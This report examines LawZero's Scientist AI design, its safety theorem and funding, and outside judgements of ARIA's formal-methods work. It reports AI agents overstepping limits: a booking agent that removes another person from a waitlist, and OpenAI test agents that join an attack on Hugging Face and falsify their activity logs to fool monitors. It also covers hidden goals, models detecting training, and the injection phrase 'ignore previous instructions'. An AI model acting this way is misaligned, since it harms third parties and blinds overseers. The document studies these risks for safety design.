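The 2025 design already called for an AI that would explain human writing rather than imitate it. To make that possible, LawZero would first rewrite the training text, in a step called epistemic contextualisation. It would record direct measurements, the outputs of programs that have run, and proven statements as factual observations. It would record everything else as "communication acts", each stating that a particular source said something at a particular place and time.

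Take the sentence "This ladder holds 150 kg" from a manufacturer's catalogue. The training data would contain this instead:

*The manufacturer's 2025 catalogue stated: "This ladder holds 150 kg."*

The record is true even if the ladder is weak. The original sentence becomes a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. For any sourced claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for the record. Another explanation here is that the manufacturer wanted to sell ladders.

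Suppose half of all such ladders can hold 150 kg. Manufacturers advertise the figure for 90% of the strong ladders and 60% of the weak ones. The chance of finding the sentence in a catalogue is then

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75,

and the chance that it is true, once it is there, is 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%. A model trained to imitate catalogues learns the 75%. LawZero's predictor should learn both numbers and give the 60% when someone asks about the ladder. If the ladder then passes a load test that every strong ladder passes and one weak ladder in ten passes, the 60% rises to about 94%.

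### Rewarding accuracy and nothing else

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior for a fixed set of these records. Call the posterior Pₙ, where n is the number of records, and the predictor Q. The training score J measures how far Q is from the target:

J(Q) = 0 if Q = Pₙ, and J(Q) > 0 otherwise.

Bengio's team calls Pₙ honest because only the evidence and the starting probabilities determine its answers. Its answers can still be wrong, for example if the records contain too little evidence.

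The other condition is that no reward during training may depend on what a prediction causes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a Brazil footballer who has to forecast the World Cup. The player can guarantee an accurate forecast by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. The paper calls training that gives no such incentive "consequence-invariant".

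This rules out the usual practice of rewarding a model for answers that users like. It also rules out releasing two versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out better, because a version could do better by making its forecasts come true. Developers may add what happened after a release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

The rule covers only the choices made within one training run. Over several years, LawZero's staff will also choose between designs, and if they prefer those whose released versions had good results, they will still be selecting designs for their consequences.

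Formally, the condition is a symmetry. If two futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping their labels must not change how training treats a predictor. The paper's example is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. People react to the published forecast in a way that makes any forecast between 25% and 75% correct, so forecasting a 70% chance of "up" makes the real chance 70%. Accuracy therefore gives the predictor no reason to prefer one of these forecasts to another, and a predictor with a hidden goal of reaching +5 could forecast "up" when the number was below 5 and "down" when it was above.

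Let b(z) be the predictor's lean towards "up" when the number is z, meaning its forecast minus one half. The symmetry requires

b(−z) = −b(z).

A predictor that leans up by 0.2 at +3 must therefore lean down by 0.2 at −3. To reach +5, it would have to lean up at both points, so a symmetric predictor can't pursue that goal. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, and the team acknowledges this gap. The team requires symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. Even so, they call the requirement strong and hard to test from outside.

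The main accuracy result is that, with enough training, the share of questions that produce a confident mistake falls to zero. An example of a confident mistake is an answer above 95% when the posterior Pₙ is below 90%. The proof takes a few lines because it assumes that training brings Q close to Pₙ on almost every question people ask. Once the two are within five percentage points, such a mistake is impossible. It is not yet known whether real training gets that close or how much computing power it would take.

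### The safety theorem

People first choose a harm, H, that the system must not cause. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, its answers would make H too much more likely than no answers at all. The paper measures the increase in log-odds:

a(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | guarded answers) − logit Pₙ(H | no answers),

where logit p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and a decrease counts as zero. If the system raises the chance of H from 1% to 2%, a(Q) is about 0.7. This is a relative measure, so the limit needs careful choice. A limit of 0.5 would reject that increase of one percentage point but accept one from 30% to 41%.

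Next, the team sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar training scores. The theorem uses two numbers:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band.

The theorem holds at every step of training:

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If, in each band, at most one in a million untrained networks is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. The proof averages over the bands in which training could end. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C × R, so the average is too. The theorem also assumes that training never produces a network that random initialization could not have produced.

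The result is meant to cover imperfect training. The 2025 claim that more computing power brings safety applied only as that power approached infinity, and a network might pass through a dangerous stage on the way. But under the theorem, showing that a network is safe depends entirely on C and R, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can calculate either in practice. If C were a million in the example, the limit would be 100%, which is no protection.

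R is especially hard to measure. Almost every untrained network is inaccurate, so a random sample reveals very little about the accurate networks that developers would use. The team proposes that researchers search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find many would not prove it.

The appendix gives a weaker result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough training, the guarded predictor approaches an ideal predictor that uses the exact Pₙ, and it is safe if the ideal predictor is safe. Developers would still have to check that the ideal predictor is safe, because the guardrail evaluates answers one at a time and small risks add up.

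### Why a coordinated lie should be rare

Bengio's team gives two reasons to expect few dangerous predictors. A serious harm usually takes many steps, so to allow one, a predictor would have to misclassify many dangerous things as safe, and each false answer moves it away from the posterior and worsens its training score. The false answers would also have to be consistent with one another and with the predictor's true answers. If it understates a danger in English, it must also understate it in French and in every paraphrase.

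The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to let through 100 harmful replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band would wrongly let through any given harmful reply, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

An appendix makes a similar argument with geometry. Picture a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one direction for each independent way of being wrong. Say there are 1,000 directions, and the predictor is dangerous only if at least 10% of the arrow's squared length lies in ten particular ones. If arrows point in random directions, an average of 1% lies there. The paper's formula puts the chance of 10% or more below

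exp[−500 × (0.1 ln 10 + 0.9 ln(0.9 ÷ 0.99))] ≈ 4 × 10⁻³².

A real predictor would answer far more than 1,000 questions, which would make the chance smaller still.

Both calculations assume that errors are scattered at random, but a neural network's errors often have a common cause. Suppose one network in 1,000 learns to treat flattery as always harmless. That single mistake could lead it to pass all 10,000 of the chatbot's replies, and the dangerous share would be about 1 in 1,000. The paper says that its theorem does not assume independence. It also says that its estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the training score barely penalises, and it does not rule out that they do.

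Lying may also reduce the predictor's accuracy only slightly. The paper requires safety questions to make up a minimum share of training. If that share were 10%, and a lie affected one safety question in 1,000, the predictor would answer only one training question in 10,000 falsely. The argument therefore depends much more on dangerous predictors being rare than on the training score penalizing them. LawZero goes further in its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), promising "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". A guardrail that withholds answers does involve a trade-off for users, who sometimes get no answer.

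### Could a goal hide inside the network?

Training can produce a network that carries out its own search for ways to reach a goal, even if that goal was not part of the training score. AI researchers call this an inner optimiser. Training a network to predict might make one more likely, since the network must learn how scheming works to predict people who scheme.

Bengio's team replies that the predictor can represent a schemer without being one, and that a hidden goal is harmless until it changes the predictor's answers. To do damage, an inner optimiser would have to produce the same coordinated errors as any other dangerous predictor, so the theorem covers it. That is correct, but it gives no new reason to think C is small, because an inner optimiser is a common cause that could produce thousands of matching errors.

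Explanations provide a separate check. For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes a set of intermediate statements in ordinary language, the predictor estimates the probability of each, and the system averages over several sets. A goal that shaped the reasoning should then appear in statements that people can read. Training would penalise steps that looked plausible but did not support the conclusion, because the probabilities would be inconsistent.

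This helps only with reasoning that the network expresses in words. Uncovering information that a network has learned but doesn't express is an old problem in AI safety, known as eliciting latent knowledge. The team acknowledges that it has solved only part of this problem.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Some forecasts come true because people believe them, like the trusted election forecast in the 2025 paper. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic. If they panic whenever the published forecast is 50% or higher, forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate.

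The predictor treats a published forecast as an outside intervention, written do(forecast = q), and estimates what would follow. A forecast is self-consistent if

q = Q(failure | do(forecast = q)).

When there are several such values, a separate program called the scaffold, rather than the predictor, chooses between them using a written rule that people can audit. For the bank, a rule that prefers less harm would choose 5%.

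Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, the actual chance might be 10% after such a forecast and 90% after a lower one. The scaffold would then publish the forecast with the smallest error. In this example, that forecast is about 50%, which is still wrong by 40 percentage points.

This is a good answer to the worry about training, because training doesn't reward the predictor for making either forecast come true. But the system as a whole still chooses which future happens, and someone has to write the rule for that choice. The right choice is obvious for a bank, but for an election LawZero would need a rule that both parties could accept.

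### Can anyone trust the marking of the text?

LawZero has set out what the marking must achieve but has not published a program that does the marking. It would have to process an enormous amount of text, and its mistakes would enter the predictor's evidence as facts. As its main precaution, the paper proposes treating nearly everything as a claim. It also recommends checking for suspicious records and using more caution where the marking is doubtful.

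The boundary between facts and claims is unclear in LawZero's documents. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's explainer gives the link between smoking and a higher risk of lung cancer. Neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. Elsewhere, the paper classes published scientific theories as claims. Somebody will have to decide when a theory is well enough established to count as a fact, and the predictor will depend on that judgment.

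Marking offers some protection against deliberate manipulation. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor receives a record that somebody wrote them, and it has no training in following instructions. A false article is likewise evidence only that someone published it. An attacker could still plant the same falsehood in a large part of the data or attack the marking program itself, and the paper does not claim that marking prevents either.

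A subtler worry is that the predictor might learn that "X is true" means "well-informed people would say X", because almost all its data outside mathematics and the natural sciences will be claims. The team expects this reading to fail because it would conflict with measurements and with other things the network has learned. A single fact can also explain many reports, which is simpler than explaining each report separately. This argument is convincing for claims about ladders, which people can test. In history or politics, far fewer measurements are available to reveal the difference, and the team describes its expectation as an assumption to test. They suggest comparing the predictor's answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

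*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) describes a smaller version of the idea. It treats the truth of each step in a language model's reasoning as a hidden variable. The method searches for the combination of true and false steps that best fits the correct final answer, then trains a model to recognise errors without being shown that answer. The search requires a known correct answer, which nobody has for most contested claims about the world.

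### What the argument leaves out

The paper's safety argument requires a predictor trained from scratch. Bengio's team explicitly excludes one that starts as an existing language model, since such a model has already learned to imitate people. LawZero planned to build its early guardrail from an existing language model, so the safety argument does not cover the version it can build soonest. The team says that experiments with this version could still provide useful evidence.

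The theorem also measures danger by Pₙ, the system's own ideal beliefs. If the records contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, even a perfectly honest predictor will underestimate the risk. ARIA's certificates had the same weakness.

The theorem also does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, harms that arise when several predictors interact, or data that someone has selected to push the posterior in a particular direction. People must still choose H, which the paper calls very difficult.

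The team also states that its guarantees do not stop anyone from putting the predictor inside an agent. In the agents LawZero plans, the scaffold would hold the goals and take the actions, and the safety of these agents would need a separate argument.

That arrangement puts LawZero at a commercial disadvantage because it can't improve its predictor by rewarding it for completing tasks, as companies do with their agents. Such rewards would depend on consequences, so the theorem would no longer apply. The paper argues that the predictor need not be less capable than a language model with the same data and computing power, because the marked text contains everything in the original, but it presents no test of this.

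### One layer among several

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat Scientist AI as one safeguard in a larger system that combines a supervisory model with ordinary software controls, independent checks and monitoring. Qinghua Lu works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, but Bengio runs LawZero, so the paper is not an independent endorsement.

In the paper's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The harness, software that controls the agent's permissions and connections, then allows the patch, requests a safer plan or refers the decision to a person.

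Recent accidents show why a predictor alone would not be enough. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an AI agent to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the first person on the list. A good predictor might have warned against this, but a simple permission check would have stopped it.

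In a much more serious case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some found a way to make their activity records show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on those records would have evaluated the wrong action, even if its estimates were honest. Lu and Bengio therefore recommend a separate monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel, so the agent can't alter them.

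OpenAI noticed unauthorised messages between agents in May but did not recognise the wider danger, and the tests continued until July. An estimate of the probability of harm would have helped then only if somebody had acted on it.

### What LawZero has tested

By early December 2026, LawZero had not demonstrated Scientist AI at large scale or published results from a trained predictor. There was no sign of a public model, or of the safety benchmarks for which LawZero had received a Gates Foundation grant in August 2025. Bengio had planned to compare small models trained on the same data by the old and new methods, which would provide the first real evidence on whether the new method works.

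The one experiment LawZero lists on its research page is about existing language models. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues took models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and disturbed each model's internal activity while it read one sentence. They either switched off part of the activity, a technique called dropout that developers sometimes use during training, or added random noise. Then they gave the model a multiple-choice question asking which sentence it was reading when they disturbed its activity.

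All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples to tell dropout from noise. The largest Qwen model could do so to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger. Its accuracy fell when the researchers gave it examples with the labels swapped, which suggests that it already matched the labels to the correct disturbances to some extent.

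The experiment matters for safety because a model that can detect dropout might also detect when it is in training and behave differently afterwards. That is a reason to worry about mainstream models, and perhaps any large network, including LawZero's own. The experiment is not evidence that the predictor would be honest or accurate.

On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

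## 2026: Canada and Germany fund LawZero, and where other funders put their money

LawZero's safety argument applies only to a predictor trained from scratch, and training a large one would cost far more than the roughly US$35m LawZero had raised from philanthropists by spring 2026. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300m for LawZero, about three times the budget of ARIA's whole programme.

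### How the public money reached LawZero

Bengio's plan always needed a richer partner, and Waters reported at the launch that LawZero hoped to find one among governments or research institutions.

Canada and Germany came to fund LawZero through industrial policy. In December 2025, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, agreed at a G7 meeting in Montreal to launch a Canada–Germany Digital Alliance. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025), they emphasised "growing commercial champions" that could compete worldwide. They would begin with a joint declaration to encourage the commercialisation and adoption of AI in both countries.

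The ministers signed the declaration in Munich on 14 February 2026. It deals mainly with computing infrastructure, research, commercialisation and skills, but also names safe-by-design AI, including LawZero's work, as a possible area for cooperation. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentions no money for LawZero.

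Five days later, Solomon said in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*, reports that LawZero was starting a fundraising campaign to grow from about 15 staff at its launch to more than 200. LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted from Ottawa or in total.

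Nvidia made the next contribution on 27 July, donating computing power. LawZero didn't disclose the gift's value or quantity, so outsiders can't tell whether it is enough for a few small experiments or for a large training run. Nvidia also sells chips to the companies whose agents LawZero wants to restrain. This isn't an obvious conflict of interest, since a guardrail that checks every action would need chips too.

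Solomon and Wildberger announced the C$300m at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal.

### What the C$300m will pay for

LawZero (2026) describes the funding as a commitment of "up to" C$300m, although some news outlets ran headlines saying that LawZero had received the money.

Germany is to provide half of the funding, or about €100m, according to *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute. That leaves up to C$150m for Canada. The German digital ministry said its money would support research and development at LawZero's new German site.

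This site is the Berlin office, which LawZero describes as a way to expand its work in Europe. If all the German money has to support work there, LawZero will need a Berlin research group big enough to make good use of €100m, and its managers will have to build that group while also expanding in Montreal.

LawZero will spend part of the funding on computing. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that it will set up dedicated "sovereign" infrastructure in Canada with Hypertec and 5C, two Canadian data-centre companies. Sovereign computing usually means machines located in the country and subject to its laws, so that a foreign government or supplier can't easily cut off access. The label fits only partly here, because a Canadian data centre will probably still need foreign chips. Fortin (2026), in *Canada et Allemagne misent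 jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio*, writes that only part of the new infrastructure will be in Canada, but does not say where the rest will go.

Several important terms are missing from Fortin's and AFP's accounts:

- the number of years the funding covers
- any milestones or conditions that LawZero must meet
- the split between cash and computing
- the division of the computing budget between Canada and Germany.

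The length of the funding period alone could change how significant the announcement is. LawZero would receive C$100m a year if the full C$300m were spread over three years, but only C$30m a year over ten. At 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, close to the rate of recent years, C$30m is about US$21m, only slightly more than the US$20m a year that Bengio planned to spend when LawZero had 15 staff.

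As a rough estimate, if LawZero employed 200 people for three years at C$250,000 each a year, including office space and equipment, staff would cost C$150m. That would leave another C$150m, or about US$105m, for computing, which is still much less than a leading system costs. LawZero could afford a serious test of its method at a much larger scale than before. To match the leading models, it would still need a more efficient method, more gifts like Nvidia's or a partner with its own data centres.

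The public money probably makes the project much larger than it would otherwise have been. Bengio had expected the first donations to last until about the end of 2026, and the governments announced their funding less than four months before then. At the same exchange rate, their C$300m is about US$210m, six times what philanthropists had given by the spring. Other donors might have kept LawZero going, but there is little sign that they would have paid for growth on this scale.

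### Sovereignty, industry and safety

In the December and February documents, Canada and Germany gave mostly economic reasons for working together. They wanted to depend less on foreign technology and help their companies grow. Solomon made a similar argument in September, when he called Scientist AI "homegrown innovation" that would strengthen Canada's sovereign AI capacity and help build the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms".

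The ministers emphasized safety more when they spoke about LawZero itself. In New Delhi, Solomon said that safety research had to develop alongside AI's capabilities. In September, Wildberger described the project as an alternative to autonomous agents that people might be unable to control.

By then, ministers could not easily avoid the subject of AI safety. Riehl notes that researchers from large AI companies had recently warned that AI could kill everyone. On the day of the announcement, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would invite the leading companies to talks about slowing down. AFP also reports that US trade and foreign policy had pushed Canada and the EU to look for other allies, and a joint AI project suited that purpose.

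LawZero makes its own case on safety grounds. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. LawZero was trying to raise more money then, and the formal argument for its design did not appear until July. After the September announcement, LawZero also adopted some of the governments' language, saying that the new computing would help anchor critical AI infrastructure and expertise in Canada.

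Both sets of reasons support hiring researchers and building a data centre, but success would mean different things for Canada and LawZero. Canada could gain skilled jobs, computing capacity and a closer relationship with Germany even if Scientist AI never worked. LawZero wants to reduce the risk from AI, and the project does that only if the system works and the companies with the most powerful agents use it. Most of those companies are in the United States or China.

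"On Canadian terms" could also conflict with LawZero's aim of making its technology a "global public good", because a government that has paid for a valuable technology may want domestic companies to have it first. If only Canadian and German companies could use the guardrail, most of the world's AI agents would remain unchecked.

### Can LawZero stay independent of the governments that fund it?

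At its launch, LawZero said its nonprofit structure would insulate it from market and government pressures. Its website now thanks "government partners" and claims insulation only from market pressures. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because a nonprofit has no shareholders demanding a profit but can still face demands from a large public funder.

LawZero relies mainly on its board, and also on a separate advisory council, to keep it to its mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit. In January 2026 it appointed directors including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (LawZero, 2026). Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board, and Bengio is a member. The advisory council began with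 one member, Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden.

None of the directors' published biographies lists a current post in the Canadian or German government, which offers some protection from government influence. But LawZero chose them eight months before the C$300m announcement, so the appointments do not show how it would handle a dispute with either government. The directors may also one day have to refuse a funder's demand, yet their priorities for their first year included overseeing fundraising.

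Refusing a government could cost LawZero a large share of its funding. If both governments pay the full amount and no other donor gives more, they will have supplied about US$210m of LawZero's US$245m, or 86%, excluding Nvidia's gift. Having two government funders helps a little, because LawZero could lose one and keep the other. This helps less if each half of the government money is tied to work in one country, because LawZero could not then use German money to keep its Montreal laboratory open.

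The Canadian and German governments may want an early demonstration, a preference for local companies or a say in who gets access. Any of these could affect safety, even though neither government is likely to ask Bengio for a more dangerous AI. For example, if a payment depended on releasing its early guardrail, LawZero might release it too soon, although the safety theorem does not cover that version.

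If milestone payments depended on good results after release, LawZero would have a financial reason to select designs for their consequences, which it tries to keep out of training for safety reasons. Tying payments instead to a test on past data, or on questions whose answers LawZero's staff did not know, would avoid much of this problem.

ARIA dealt with some of these questions in advance through the conditions on its £18m award. It also held a competition, whereas Canada and Germany named LawZero seven months before they announced the money. ARIA's competition attracted few serious rivals, and one held by Canada and Germany might have done the same, but it would have made the two governments explain why they preferred LawZero's design to others.

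To judge LawZero's independence, outsiders would need to know who will own the trained models, who can delay publication, and what happens to the funding if the board decides a system is unsafe to release. A public funding agreement could cover all three points without revealing technical secrets.

### Where other funders put their money

Few other AI safety funders have made a comparable commitment to a new design. The amounts below are budgets, pledges and gifts in different currencies, so adding them up would be misleading.

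| Funder | Amount | Aim | Different design or mainstream AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Germany | Up to C$300m committed | Develop Scientist AI | Different design |
| ARIA | £59m budget | At first, AI that acts only behind a gatekeeper; now, tools for verified software and controllers | Different design at first; now mostly checks on what mainstream AI produces |
| Schmidt Sciences | Undisclosed share of nearly US$30m | Launch LawZero | Different design |
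| Gates Foundation | Undisclosed | Safety benchmarks and algorithms at LawZero | Supports a different design, but benchmarks could also test mainstream AI |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$1m pledged | Alignment research with its UK counterpart | Probably mostly mainstream AI |
| Jan Beckers | €50m pledged | Reduce risks from advanced AI | Not specified |

Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation associated with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). It funded the early research, when donors could have little idea whether the design would work. The Gates Foundation's later grant had a narrower purpose.

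In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced a partnership with the UK on alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. Most such research concerns models like today's. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* quotes Solomon as hoping the partnership will make the next generation of AI reliable as well as powerful.

Canada's share of the LawZero commitment could be 150 times as large as that pledge. The gap may have causes other than how promising Ottawa thinks a new design is. Researchers can study an existing model on a modest budget, while LawZero has to pay to train its own. The LawZero money also goes to an organisation in Canada, while the pledge went to a foreign partner.

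Beckers, a German technology investor, made his pledge in Berlin a few hours before the ministers spoke in Montreal. *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026) says he will provide the money over three to seven years, or about €7m to €17m a year. His €50m is half of Germany's contribution to LawZero. He could have much more influence on small research groups than on LawZero, for which even €17m a year would be a minor addition.

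Since ARIA changed course, all the money in the table that clearly supports a different design has gone to LawZero. Its donors can't treat one another's gifts as independent evidence that the design is good, because later funders may have relied on Bengio's reputation or on earlier gifts. None of the gifts will produce the intended system if a large predictor can't be trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior closely enough.

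By contrast, the US National Science Foundation divided US$10.9m among 11 projects in 2023. At the same average, US$210m would pay for about 210 projects. Funders could then compare many ideas and drop the bad ones, but no project could afford to train a large predictor. A compromise would be to pay LawZero in stages and reserve some of the money for rival designs and for outside teams to test LawZero's results. Canada and Germany can still do this if their agreement makes part of the C$300m conditional on those results.

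## How outsiders judge these programmes

Most published assessments cover the methods behind these programmes, and few cover how well ARIA or LawZero has used its money. In June 2026 the US research organisation RAND published a survey by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving in which formal-methods experts rated work for importance and tractability (how readily effort produces progress). Its aim was to find out whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

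That question fits ARIA's 2026 programme much better than its 2024 one. An expert could want engineers to verify the servers that run a model and still doubt that anyone can prove what the model will do to a power grid. High ratings for verified infrastructure would therefore support ARIA's cybersecurity call, but not the gatekeeper or LawZero's predictor.

RAND also has a stake in the field. Galois' *High Voltage* describes an AI-assisted verification project for critical infrastructure that RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, appeared as "of RAND" in *The Great Security Update*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast on the same subject. These ties don't make the ratings wrong, but people who have chosen to work on formal methods will tend to think the field matters, so their views on its tractability deserve more weight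 than their views on its importance.

A broader group considered the work less important. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field of AI security, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth. It suggests proving, for example, that an AI agent can't upload more than a fixed amount of data. If a model's weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one gigabyte a day, stealing the weights through that connection would take 1,000 days, however clever the agent was. The specification only counts bytes, so writing it doesn't require defining harm or modelling human behaviour. But the limit wouldn't protect a password, which fits into a few bytes.

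### Agents are harder to verify than software

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents built on language models. It reports that when an AI translates an instruction from ordinary language into a formal rule, the result is usually a valid formula but often doesn't mean what the person meant.

ARIA's vaccine store example shows how an AI could mistranslate a safety rule. Someone asks for a rule that the store must stay below 8°C, and the AI writes "at every moment, the store will later be below 8°C". The formula is valid, and a verifier might well accept a proof of it, but it would allow the store to sit at 20°C for a week as long as it eventually cooled down. ARIA plans to show reviewers awkward cases, which is a sensible response because a single case of a warm store would expose the error.

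Runtime monitoring, in which a program checks each action as the agent proposes it, is the most mature method in the review. It is the only one that developers have demonstrably used in real products, although its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. LawZero's guardrail would be such a monitor.

Blocking unsafe actions also has limited value. In one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor stopped most of the individually unsafe actions, but the agents still did not reliably finish their tasks safely. The review calls this the "verifier tax". One reason is that a guardrail has to catch every unsafe action in a task. If a hypothetical agent proposes five, and the guardrail has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, it catches all five only 59% of the time. If the agent then finds a safe way to finish in half of those cases, it completes about 30% of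 its tasks safely. Results on two later benchmarks were similar, but the main result comes from a single study.

No method in the review met all five of its criteria. These require a method to never approve an unsafe plan, never reject a safe one, work on large systems, use rules that mean what people intended, and leave the agent able to do its job. ARIA's original gatekeeper would have prioritised the first criterion over the second by rejecting any controller that nobody could prove safe. LawZero is trying to make its rules match what people intended, and in exchange it offers an estimate of risk instead of the proof ARIA wanted.

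A fair judgement also depends on what people expect a proof to add. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson likens guaranteed safe AI to the computer models structural engineers use to estimate how much load a bridge can bear, but he objects that its supporters expect much stronger guarantees than such models provide. ARIA's tools could be as useful as those engineering models even if they don't provide the guarantees supporters expect.

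### Who can inspect ARIA

Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency in 2022. Ministers wanted to spare a small organisation the administrative work, although DARPA, the US agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer freedom of information requests. The public therefore can't demand to see the applications for the cancelled £18m award or the reviewers' assessments. Dalrymple said he would probably have rejected every applicant, but outsiders can't check whether any was good enough.

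Although ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, British universities are subject to it, so anyone can ask Oxford or Birmingham about its ARIA contracts. A university may withhold commercially sensitive details, and private companies such as HASH don't have to answer.

The head of the National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts. This is a useful check on whether ARIA has recorded its spending properly, but it does not assess whether £59m was a sensible amount to bet on mathematical proofs. ARIA has also voluntarily published both versions of the thesis, its calls for proposals and a frank interview about the cancellation. That is more than many funders publish about a change of plan, but ARIA decides what to leave out.

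The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, looks at AI safety more widely. Its summary praises the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, and does not mention ARIA. The summary lists ten gaps in the country's safety framework, two of which matter a great deal to ARIA's original plan.

One gap is the lack of agreed definitions of acceptable harm and risk. A gatekeeper needs one, and ARIA had to invent its sample limit of 1 in 10,000. If Parliament set limits for particular uses, engineers would have a specification with some democratic authority. The other gap is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. A legal duty to provide it could give companies a reason to buy tools they would otherwise ignore.

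Neither change would necessarily favour formal proofs. The committee also wants "safety-proof evidence" before companies release a model, but the relevant chapter is headed "Pre-release safety evidence", and ordinary tests might satisfy such a rule. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also thinks the UK could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, meaning services that check whether AI systems can be trusted. It is collecting evidence on a global AI safety convention that the UK could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Dalrymple hoped for such an agreement in his first thesis, but ARIA has since stopped planning around one.

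### The sums in proportion

ARIA's £59m is about US$77m at US$1.30 to the pound, which is close to the rate of recent years. The Canadian and German commitment of up to C$300m is about US$210m at the rate used earlier. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to about US$740bn for the year, or roughly US$84m an hour.

For comparison with the grants, AMI, a company founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised US$1.03bn in 2026 to build AI that learns how the physical world behaves, as an alternative to language models. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, urges spending US$1.5bn over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, for safety-critical uses. DARPA's earlier ANSR programme worked on the same approach with a budget of about US$47m.

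| Sum | In US dollars | Time the four companies would take to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's budget for Safeguarded AI | 77m | 55 minutes |
| Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero | Up to 210m | 2.5 hours |
| AMI's fundraising | 1.03bn | 12 hours |
| Carchidi's proposal | 1.5bn | 18 hours |

ARIA's money is also spread over about four years, so the real gap is wider than the table suggests.

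The grants can still matter despite being smaller than the companies' capital spending. That spending goes mostly on buildings and equipment, much of which serves customers who have nothing to do with leading AI models. Theoretical work, such as finding a good way to certify a power grid, needs far less equipment. The comparison is more worrying for LawZero, which needs a lot of computing power.

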